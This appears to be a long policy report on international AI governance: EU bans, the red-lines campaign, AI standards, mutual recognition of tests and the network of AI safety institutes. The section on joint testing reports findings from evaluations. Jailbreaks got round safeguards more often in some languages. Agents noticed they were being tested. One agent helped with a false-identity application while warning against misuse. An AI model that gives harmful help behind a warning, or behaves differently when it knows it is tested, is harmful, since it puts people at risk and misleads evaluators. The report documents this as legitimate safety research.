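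The preamble explains the scope of the new bans. A maker may build a model that is technically capable of producing such images, but may not put on the European market a system intended for that purpose, or one where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and reasonable safeguards are missing. Someone who uses an AI system breaks the ban only by trying to make the material. For adults, the ban covers realistic images of identifiable people who have not agreed to them, so it excludes cartoons. Developers may test whether their safeguards against abuse material work.

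Whether the ban covers a general image generator depends on its safeguards, which must match the state of the art and hold up against foreseeable attempts to get round them. Applying even this ban, which looks like one of the simplest, therefore requires judgments about managing risk.

### The call for global red lines

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It began with about 200 prominent supporters and now has more than 300, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

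The campaign does not commit to any particular limit. Its examples are either things people should not do with AI, such as giving it authority over nuclear launches, or capabilities AI systems should not have, such as being able to attack critical infrastructure after an uncontrolled release. Leaving the limits open made it easier for so many people to sign, but governments still have to do most of the work of defining them.

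In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was still asking for this groundwork five weeks before the campaign's deadline, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

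Two days after the campaign's launch, but not in response to it, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A UN-run system of enforcement is very unlikely while that policy lasts, though the policy does not rule out a narrow deal between governments.

### A treaty with a shared definition and no list of bans

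The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to being a binding international agreement on AI in general. Its members and several outside countries negotiated it, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It uses the common definition and requires each party to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no risk classes and bans no uses, but each party must consider for itself whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

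The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including five of the FCAI's seven governments: Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The database's log shows no other ratification through the end of June 2026.

The Council of Europe says the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from its member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Only the EU has ratified so far, so four more signatories have to do so. Even if all four ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

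The treaty may also apply differently from place to place, because parties can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through the AI Act, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Negotiators probably won more signatures by allowing this choice, but a company operating in all three places would have to check three sets of rules.

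### Does the order hold?

| Proposed or actual ban | Common risk classes first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU's first eight bans | In the same law | Binding, with fines |
| EU's two new bans | Yes | Binding, with fines |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance, UNESCO | No | Recommendation |
| AI control of nuclear launches, United States and China | No | Statement by the two leaders |
| Sexual deepfakes, United States and EU | No | Separate laws that differ |
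| Autonomous weapons, UN | No | No treaty |
| Joint redlines of the seven governments | No | No agreement |

The only binding bans in the table that several countries share are in the EU, which also has common risk classes. This only weakly supports Kerry and colleagues, because the EU, unlike the other groups, also has a parliament, a court and the power to make law for 27 countries. Those institutions produced the classes and the bans together, so the classes may not have made the bans possible.

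The EU's timetable also suggests that governments can enforce a ban before the risk classes below it are working. Its first bans took effect 34 months before the main duties for high-risk uses, which are due to apply at the end of 2027.

Outside the EU, governments have endorsed bans without agreeing on common risk classes, but only in weak forms. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The red lines campaign counts this as agreement by 193 states. The United States wasn't a member of UNESCO at the time. China was one of the 193, although Kerry and colleagues had wanted redlines partly as a counterweight to China's use of AI. Governments this different probably interpret the recommendation differently.

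The campaign argues for starting with narrow bans because they are the "lowest common denominator". Rival states that disagree about hiring software still share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross their borders. They don't need a general theory of risk to agree on such bans, and waiting for one could take too long given the danger. Arms control offers a precedent. In 1995, governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, without first ranking all weapons by the harm they cause.

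Sexual deepfakes are a good test of the usual argument that countries cannot apply a ban alike without a common framework. The United States has also acted against them. Its 2025 Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. If a company's image generator has poor safeguards, a user could trick it into undressing a photograph of a colleague and then post the result. In the EU, the company may have broken the law by putting the generator on the market. Under the American act, the user has committed the crime, and the platform must remove the image on request. Both governments condemn these images, but they place different demands on the company that made the tool.

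The reply is right that a shared prohibition is not enough, but that doesn't mean governments need common classes for every use of AI. To treat the image generator alike, the EU and the United States would have to agree on who is responsible and how good the safeguards must be, but they wouldn't have to agree on hiring tools. Other proposed limits need a shared measurement. One of the campaign's examples would ban AI that persuades people better than human experts and manipulates large populations, so somebody would have to decide how to test persuasion and which experts to compare the AI with. For countries whose classes never converge, Kerry and colleagues suggested a public table matching each country's categories to the others'.

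Limiting talks to a narrow subject doesn't guarantee agreement either. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the Red Cross were still calling for urgent negotiations (AsiaOne, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Governments disagree partly about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much human control is enough. But countries that expect to gain from these weapons also have little reason to give them up, and common risk classes wouldn't change that.

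The least convincing part of the 2021 reasoning may be the idea that agreement on risk lets governments lengthen the list later. The EU lengthened its own list in 2026 after apps for undressing people in photographs had spread. Legislators added that use by name instead of deriving the new bans from a general formula. They could do this within two years of the original Act partly because the Act requires the Commission to keep the list under review. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits gave it a similar advantage. Governments that want a list of redlines to grow should probably put more effort into such a procedure than into a complete ranking of risks.

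## Standards and mutual recognition of tests

The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly because the technical standards were late. A law can require software that reads medical scans to be accurate, but the maker still needs to know how to measure accuracy, on which patients, and what records to keep. Standards bodies work out these details. When two governments rely on the same standard, each can more easily accept tests done in the other's country.

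### How a standard is made

ISO and IEC write most of their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and experts from companies, universities and government do the drafting. The IEEE's members are individuals.

ISO/IEC 42007, a planned guide for people who design schemes for certifying AI systems, illustrates the process. On 2 July 2024, the committee opened a vote on whether to start the project, and it registered the project that November, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007*, an entry in a standards database. Experts then wrote a working draft. Voting on a fuller committee draft began on 20 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. The next version, which Germany's standards body issued as DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), was open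 for public comment until 3 November 2026. A draft at this stage passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The project has taken over two years so far, and it will produce high-level guidance that others must turn into tests.

### Did vocabulary come first?

Kerry and colleagues wanted standards on vocabulary first, then on risk and management, which matter in every industry, and then on particular applications. ISO and IEC published their standards in roughly that order.

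| Document | Published |
|---|---|
| Collection of AI use cases | 2021 |
| Guidance for company boards (38507) | By April 2022 |
| Vocabulary (22989) | July 2022 |
| Guidance on risk management (23894) | February 2023 |
| Management system (42001) | December 2023 |
| Rules for firms that certify management systems (42006) | July 2025 |
| AI terms for health care; bias in health care AI | Early drafts in June 2026 |

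The collection of use cases is only a partial exception, because it describes applications and sets no requirements.

The drafting was much less orderly. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee, records that SC 42 approved the plan for the management system standard in October 2020, 21 months before the vocabulary was published. Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List* dates the finished standard to December 2023. If the drafters had waited for the published vocabulary and then taken the same 38 months, they would have finished in September 2025. A draft vocabulary was evidently enough to work from, so the finished one was an enabling step rather than a prerequisite.

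The vocabulary also went out of date quickly. ISO (2022) published it four months before ChatGPT appeared, and in June 2026 ISO's project list still showed the amendment on generative AI as a draft. Work on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on the data that incident reports should contain had barely begun. Even so, the committee has gone from 6 published standards in December 2020 to the 45 listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, although several of those concern big data and others only survey a subject.

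### The European standards

Standards carry more legal weight under the AI Act. A standard becomes a "harmonised standard" once the European Commission, which requested it, has checked it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following it meets the duty the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough.

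In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). By 21 October 2026 they had completed one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of those models to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards do.

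The quality management standard, EN 18286, went out for comment on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital rules, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. This was quick, and the European standards bodies had just changed their procedure to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the final vote if it does well in the comment round. Its drafters then deal with the comments in the next version.

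Little time remains to finish the other standards. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May 2026, so Europe finished its management standard before its risk standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for a standard on logging, the automatic recording of an AI system's operation. If the Commission then takes three months, as it did with EN 18286, companies will be able to rely on the logging standard from about the start of September. They would have about three months to adapt before the first postponed duties apply on 2 December 2027, if there are no further delays.

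Europe adopted the ISO and IEC vocabulary without changes in 2023. It also adopted their management system standard as a European standard in March 2026, but it wrote a separate one, EN 18286, for the AI Act. The international standard helps an organisation use AI responsibly while "pursuing its objectives", whereas the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. A Singaporean company certified under the international standard may therefore have to repeat much of the work before it can sell a hiring tool in France.

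Setting standards quickly also makes the process less open. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had raised the matter with the Commission. An earlier European Ombudsman document describes the complainant's questions about the transparency rules and the kinds of experts on the committee. The criticism is serious because these experts decide, in effect, how much testing satisfies a law that an elected parliament passed.

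### From a shared standard to an accepted certificate

The United Kingdom's standards body must still adopt European standards as national ones, even though the country has left the EU. That doesn't make a British certificate valid in France. Governments have to take further steps before one country accepts another's certificates, for example before Japan accepts an American certificate for tumour-marking software.

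| Step | In the example | Prerequisite? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable requirements | Both countries ask for similar accuracy on similar patients | Only if Japan accepts American rules in place of its own |
| Competent testers | An American laboratory can run the Japanese test properly | Yes |
| Accreditation | An independent body checks the laboratory, and keeps checking | Some check is, but it need not take this form |
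| Acceptance | Japanese law lets the regulator rely on the certificate | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Japan can stop accepting certificates from a laboratory that makes mistakes | No, but few regulators would sign without it |

Countries can recognise each other's tests even if their rules differ, but recognising each other's approvals requires similar rules. Suppose Japan requires tumour-detection software to find 95 percent of tumours, the United States requires 90 percent, and an American laboratory finds that a product catches 93 percent (invented figures). Japan can trust that measurement and still refuse the product. Similar rules also help with recognising tests, because the laboratory can run one test instead of two.

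Establishing competence can be the slowest step in mutual recognition. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement didn't cover every EU country until July 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on assessing each national inspectorate separately before relying on it, even though the governments had good relations.

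Governments usually leave continuing checks on testers and certifiers to accreditation bodies, which also assess one another across borders. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published requirements that these bodies can use to assess firms that certify AI management systems. But such a certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a company could hold one and still sell software that misses tumours. ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to schemes for assessing AI systems themselves, is unfinished, and Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, is helping to write it. Governments therefore have little to recognise yet outside sectors with their own tests.

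The AI Act already allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of European ones, if their country has concluded an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements. But where the Act lets makers check their own systems, there is no independent certificate to accept.

Agreements need separate rules for withdrawing recognition, because governments can end it for reasons unrelated to anyone's competence. In May 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss certificates for new medical devices. It had introduced new device rules and declined to update its agreement with Switzerland while wider talks were failing, although Swiss laboratories were no less competent than before. Swiss manufacturers suddenly needed representatives and new labels to keep selling in the EU. Governments could limit such damage by agreeing on a notice period and keeping existing certificates valid until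 they expire.

Updates complicate the mutual recognition of AI tests. A certificate describes the version that the laboratory tested, but the maker may change the software a month later. Any recognition agreement for AI therefore has to specify which changes require a new test and who decides.

### Twenty-one agreements or one scheme

Seven governments need 21 bilateral agreements (7 × 6 / 2) to recognise each other's tests, and an eighth government adds seven more. Separate agreements for health, transport and finance would bring the total for seven governments to 63, whereas each government would join a shared scheme once.

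The count makes the shared scheme look slightly better than it is, because all its members have to accept the same text. If each of the seven governments had an 80 percent chance of accepting it, independently of the others (again an invented figure), the chance that all seven would accept is 0.8 to the seventh power. That is about 21 percent, so a scheme that needs all of them would probably fail.

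The result is much better if the scheme can start with whoever is ready. Each pair has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent chance of both joining, so on average the scheme connects 13.4 of the 21 pairs. Separate agreements would connect just as many if each government were equally willing, but only after 21 negotiations. Pairwise agreements still make sense where two countries trust each other far more than they trust the rest. In a shared scheme, one careless accreditation body can also let bad certificates into every member's market.

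### Medical devices

Regulators have probably cooperated more on medical devices than in any other sector that uses AI. In October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines regulator published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers of tumour-marking software, for example, should keep test scans separate from training scans and use data from patients like those the software will serve. They should also measure how well doctors do with the software's help, since it won't be used without a doctor. In 2023 the three regulators added principles on planned changes, under which a maker describes future updates in its first application and says how it will test them. This partly solves the problem of certifying software that keeps changing.

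In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the regulators of the EU, Japan and China, published ten principles on the same subject. A small group had written the first text, and this larger and more divided group then agreed on a similar one. However, the principles are general. They set no required level of accuracy, and endorsing them does not oblige a regulator to accept another regulator's decisions.

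The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a much deeper form of cooperation. It lets a manufacturer in effect satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with one audit. An authorised auditor checks the company's quality system against the international standard ISO 13485 and then against each country's extra requirements. Four of the regulators began a pilot in 2014, and Japan joined the next year. Canada has required the audit for all but the lowest-risk devices since 2019, and the FDA accepts the reports in place of its routine inspections.

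The programme's five regulators share an audit without first having made their rules identical, which is good evidence that sharing an audit does not require full harmonisation. They did have a common core in ISO 13485, and they agreed on how to supervise the auditors. AI regulators outside medicine have the beginnings of a common core in the ISO and IEC management standard, but they do not jointly supervise auditors.

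The audit covers the manufacturer's organisation, not how well its software finds tumours. The American company still has to apply to each country to have that assessed. Some regulators rely on foreign decisions without asking for anything in return. Singapore gives a shorter review to devices that certain other regulators have approved, and Australia accepts many foreign approvals as evidence, but each makes the final decision itself. No general agreement obliges the seven governments to accept each other's approvals of AI devices.

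This caution is reasonable because software that works well in Boston may do worse in Osaka, where hospitals use different scanners and patients differ in age and build. Japan can reasonably accept an American audit of the company's record-keeping and still ask for results on Japanese scans. The standards that might settle how much local evidence is enough don't exist yet, although ISO's page on SC 42 lists several medical committees and a European device industry association as partners.

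### Tables that match one framework to another

Governments can match their guidance even if they have no tests to recognise. In October 2023, the American standards agency NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a table that matches NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. A company that has documented its bias checks under AI Verify can look up which parts of the American framework those checks address. NIST has worked on similar tables with Japan.

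These tables are cheap to make and need no legislation. Their main benefit may be saving compliance officers the time it takes to compare two long documents. But a match means only that both frameworks cover the same subject. Both might call for the maker of the hiring tool to compare its results for men and women. The table doesn't settle whether shortlisting women at 70 percent of the men's rate is acceptable, who may carry out the check, or whether either government will believe the result. A table can also go out of date when one side revises its framework, as the White House told NIST to do in July 2025.

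Because both frameworks are voluntary, the mapping didn't remove any legal barrier. It is closer to an exchange of good practices than to mutual recognition, though it would be useful preparation if the two governments ever negotiated a common test.

Matching frameworks through a common one also reduces the work. If each of the seven governments matched its rules to the ISO and IEC management standard, they would need seven tables instead of one for each of the 21 pairs. Some detail would be lost, since a Japanese rule and a Canadian rule can both resemble the same international clause without closely resembling each other.

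### Goods, services and digital trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that favour international standards cover only goods, so they apply if the tumour software comes inside a scanner. If a hospital in Osaka sends its scans to a server in Oregon and gets the marked images back, it is probably buying a service. The WTO's services agreement allows governments to recognise each other's standards and certificates. Governments that do so must give other members a chance to negotiate the same treatment. The agreement does not oblige governments as strongly to base their rules on international standards. Two companies could therefore sell identical software under different trade rules because they deliver it differently.

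The gap is smaller than it looks for physical products such as cars and scanners. It is widest for chatbots, hiring tools and other software that customers use over the internet.

Governments have begun to close the gap in a modest way through smaller trade agreements, as Kerry and colleagues proposed. The digital economy agreements between Singapore and Australia (2020), among Chile, New Zealand and Singapore (2020), and between Singapore and the United Kingdom (2022) all have articles on AI. These articles mostly commit the parties to share experience and try to develop compatible frameworks. The Singapore-Australia agreement also encourages cooperation on standards and on recognising each other's conformity checks for digital trade. None of the agreements obliges a government to accept a foreign test of an AI system. The text on electronic commerce that about 80 WTO members settled in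 July 2024 has no rules on AI standards.

Some trade agreements could hinder testing. Several forbid governments to demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, and the agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada extends this to algorithms. Exceptions let regulators ask for code in a specific investigation, but it is less clear whether they cover routine checks of every product before sale. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such a clause in the WTO talks, partly to leave room for regulating technology at home. Negotiators who want recognition of AI tests should first make sure that trade rules let testers see the code and algorithms they need.

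The wording is weak partly for lack of will and partly for lack of suitable standards. A binding duty to use international AI standards would have more effect now than in 2020, when it would have meant little because SC 42 had published only six documents, none of which set out a management system or a way to certify one.

### China in the standards bodies

Officials in several of the seven governments worry that China will use standards bodies to serve its own industrial and political interests. Companies lead standards work in most of these countries, while China's representatives in SC 42 answer to the state. Kerry and colleagues feared that China might promote its own standards abroad while keeping its market closed to foreign firms. Countries that buy Chinese network equipment may adopt Chinese technical rules along with it. The worry has some basis outside SC 42. By 2019 Chinese companies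 were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose members are governments and whose standards many poorer countries adopt.

Many engineers instead think that Chinese experts mostly contribute useful work and that the rules prevent any country from taking over. Kerry and colleagues reported, on what they called anecdotal evidence, that China-centred proposals without technical merit had made little progress in ISO, IEC or the IEEE. They also thought Chinese experts had more room for influence at the IEEE, where a country can send any number of individuals.

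The list of posts in SC 42 supports the second view. The United States has held the chair and the secretariat since the committee began, and the current chair's term runs to the end of 2027. In November 2024, China led one of the five main working groups, the one on computational approaches, and none of the joint groups with other committees. One of the eleven drafting posts that SC 42 renewed in October 2020 went to an expert from China.

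Leadership posts are an imperfect measure of influence, since a country can also shape a standard by sending many experts or proposing many projects. Still, China has one vote and few of the leading posts, so it is hard to argue that it controls the committee.

Keeping Chinese participants out also has drawbacks. After the United States restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, some American companies stayed away from standards meetings because they were unsure what they could legally say in front of Huawei's engineers. Their absence weakened American influence at those meetings for a while. In 2020 the US Commerce Department changed its rules so that they could take part again.

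Kerry and colleagues recommended welcoming Chinese participation and agreeing on penalties for obstruction. Welcoming China seems right for SC 42, where the voting rules offer decent protection and a standard without China would cover much less of the world's AI. Penalties would be harder to apply, because a delegation that stalls a draft for strategic reasons can look like one with a genuine technical objection. Paying for more independent experts (R14) would probably do more good than penalties.

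## Joint testing and joint research

Governments can run a test together instead of accepting each other's tests. Kerry and colleagues ranked such joint action among the deepest forms of cooperation on their scale, but three governments finished their first joint test of an AI model in November 2024, when hardly any of the shallower steps were complete.

### The network of testing institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed but did not join the network that followed, and Kenya joined although it had not signed, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. The network's ten founding members were the seven governments in the Forum for Cooperation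 on AI (FCAI) plus France, Kenya and South Korea.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members would share test results "as appropriate", so none has to share anything. A fact sheet from the founding meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, lists more than $11 million in pledges for research on deepfakes and other synthetic content. Each government or charity chose how to spend its own money rather than paying into a common fund. The largest pledge for the first year, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the government closed in 2025.

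Just before the launch, LaRivee (2024), in *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, advised the network to stick to technical work and avoid policy disputes. Doing so might even allow it to include Chinese scientists. The network has mostly followed this advice, but it still has the same ten members.

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same time. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), remains a member. It hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that month, and NIST (2026) says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

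The members now work mainly on how to test. After San Diego they agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objective before they begin and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not settled which results to share. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser.

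### Three joint exercises

| | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models as everyday agents, two in hacking tests |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts per language, covering five kinds of harm in ten languages | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks in nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
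| Main scores | 94.8 to 96.4% in maths, after corrections | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks passed |

The 2024 pilot used easy public tests because it was meant to check whether three teams would get the same result. Their first results differed, with Singapore scoring the model at 89.9 percent in maths and the United States at 96.4 percent. As the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains, the teams exchanged code and logs and found that they had extracted the final answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its working. With these differences removed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. If a law had required 95 percent, the same model would have failed Singapore's first test and passed the United States' test.

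Debugging could not remove the differences between the teams' scores for the model on the reading test, which were 73.3 for the British, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the Americans. The Americans had let the model reason step by step and had spent more time improving their instructions. Their score better estimates the model's best performance, while the others may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. Governments therefore have to agree on which of these they want to measure before they compare scores.

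In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the tests and native speakers from the participating institutes judged the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably.

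The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace the human judges. In Japanese, the model disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of answers. It often approved answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which judged the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about breaching the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

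The agents in the July 2025 exercise did much worse, but their low scores partly reflect clumsiness. An agent failed if it helped with fraud or leaked a password, but also if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes agents that noticed they were in a simulation. One helped to apply for an American social security number under a false identity while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent like that might behave better or worse with real data, and the test can't show which. AI judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

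The United Kingdom, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests, partly to learn which settings affect the result. The choice of test mattered most. Doubling a model's text limit hardly helped on the harder test, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. For about half the tasks in the easier test, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a laboratory that tried each task only once could have judged the model either safe or dangerous on many of them. The teams used code written by CAISI, although the United States did not take part.

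The network does not seem to have run a fourth exercise of this kind, but pairs of members have worked together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. None of the three agents they tried completed every task both correctly and safely.

### What the tests needed

Joint testing needed institutes with technical staff, but not in every country. In two of the exercises, Singapore ran most of the tests and other countries contributed what they could. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. A government with few engineers can therefore take part long before it can run a full evaluation.

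Joint testing also requires access to models. The network made this easy by using mostly models that anyone can download. For an unreleased model, testers need the developer's permission or a legal power to demand access. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary arrangements with the companies. Those tests covered biology and hacking, so they were more relevant to the problem of frontier AI than a test of school maths, but they involved only two governments.

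Governments could start joint testing without shared test methods, although they needed them to compare scores. The pilot helped to produce these methods, because the three teams discovered what they had to standardise by getting different results. The network's guidance came later.

The members also managed without a shared legal definition of AI, common risk classes, a list of red lines or mutual recognition. In 2025 the EU had its AI Act and Kenya had no comparable law, yet both could judge whether an agent should hand over a stranger's bank details. Some disagreements about risk still arose in specific cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The testers could often settle these by discussion because there were only a few hundred tasks and no company's right to sell a product depended on the answer.

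That is also the main limit of what they achieved. No government is known to have approved or blocked a product based on a joint exercise, and the two 2025 reports did not identify which model earned which score. In the language exercise, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories in Kiswahili, a gap that would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them.

### The case for a joint project before common rules

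Kerry and colleagues give six criteria for choosing a large research project (R15), a step that doesn't have to wait for their other recommendations. Suppose the governments consider building an AI system that predicts floods from satellite images and river data:

- *Global significance:* floods are a serious problem in many countries, and rivers cross borders.
- *Global scale:* the work needs more data, computing power and expertise than one government can easily supply.
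- *A public good:* companies have too little reason to build the system, and poorer countries can use it as well.
- *A collaborative test bed:* the partners have to deal with regulatory, ethical and risk questions to make it work.
- *Assessable impact:* the partners can measure both the forecasts and what they have learned about regulation.
- *A multistakeholder effort:* governments start the project, but scientists, companies and civil society help to run it.

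The fourth criterion, the test bed, is the reason to put joint action before alignment. Kerry and colleagues argue that talks about AI risk move slowly when they stay abstract, because the right answer depends on how the AI is used. Officials could spend years on how accurate AI should be in general, but the partners in the flood project would have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and who is responsible if a warning comes too late. They would also want the project to succeed, which gives them a reason to compromise. Kerry and colleagues compare this arrangement to a very large shared regulatory sandbox.

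The argument is plausible, but it depends on partners settling their differences, and they could design the project to avoid them. In 2022 and 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States ran joint prize challenges, worth $1.6 million in total, for privacy-enhancing technologies. Competitors worked on financial crime and the spread of disease. The organisers gave them synthetic data, so the two governments could go ahead without first agreeing on how to share real bank or health records.

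### CERN, the genome and the space station

Kerry and colleagues name three models for a joint project.

| | CERN | Human Genome Project | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1954, with twelve European states | 1990, led by the United States | 1998, with fifteen governments |
| Cost | About 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year now | About $3 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Founding conditions | No European country could match American accelerators alone | Laboratories could divide a clear task among themselves | The Cold War was over, and Russia had long experience of space stations |
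| Agreed beforehand | A treaty on civilian research, open publication and payment by national income | No treaty among the partners | A treaty that leaves each partner's law in force in its own modules |
| Settled later | One radiation safety agreement for the French and Swiss parts of the site (2010) | Rapid public release of data (1996) | A code of conduct for crews (2000) |

The Human Genome Project supports the argument best. US guidelines from 1992 let researchers keep data private for up to six months. In 1996, when large-scale sequencing was about to begin, the leading laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new sequences within a day. They needed this to avoid duplicating each other's work, and other fields of biology later adopted similar rules. But the project did not lead to a common patent law, which the partners did not need to finish the genome. A 1998 EU directive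 allows patents on isolated human genes, while the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented.

CERN's founders agreed on money, votes and publication before they built anything. They also excluded military work, which let them avoid the hardest question in nuclear physics. Physicists from many countries have worked there under common safety rules since, but their governments still regulate nuclear power very differently. The radiation agreement shows a project can lead to a shared rule, though this rule covers a single site and came 56 years after CERN began.

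The space station partners mostly chose to keep their own laws rather than align them. An invention made in the Japanese module counts as made in Japan, and each government keeps jurisdiction over its own astronauts. But in 1993, the prospect of joining the project did lead Russia to agree to follow international guidelines on missile exports. The United States, which was bringing Russia in, had more leverage before Russia became a partner than it would have had afterwards.

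Joint projects lead partners to agree mostly on the rules the projects can't work without, so the choice of project matters. A shared model for reading medical scans, for example, would help governments reach common rules on medical AI only if hospitals in every partner country had to use it, because each regulator would then have to approve the same product. A joint flood forecast would be easier to start but would lead to agreement on fewer rules.

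Kerry and colleagues worried that such projects had flourished in the friendlier 1990s, and noted that Russia had announced it would leave the space station by 2025. Despite the war in Ukraine, Russia agreed in 2023 to stay until 2028, but CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. The station's partners depend on each other's modules to keep it in orbit, while CERN could run its collider without Russia.

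### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

The idea of a CERN for AI is older than the 2021 proposal and has meant several different things. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wanted a research network and a central facility. Kerry and colleagues report that CLAIRE's plan for AI in climate observation received €50 million from the European Commission. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a much larger institution to develop advanced and trustworthy AI, at an estimated cost of €30 to 35 billion over the first three years.

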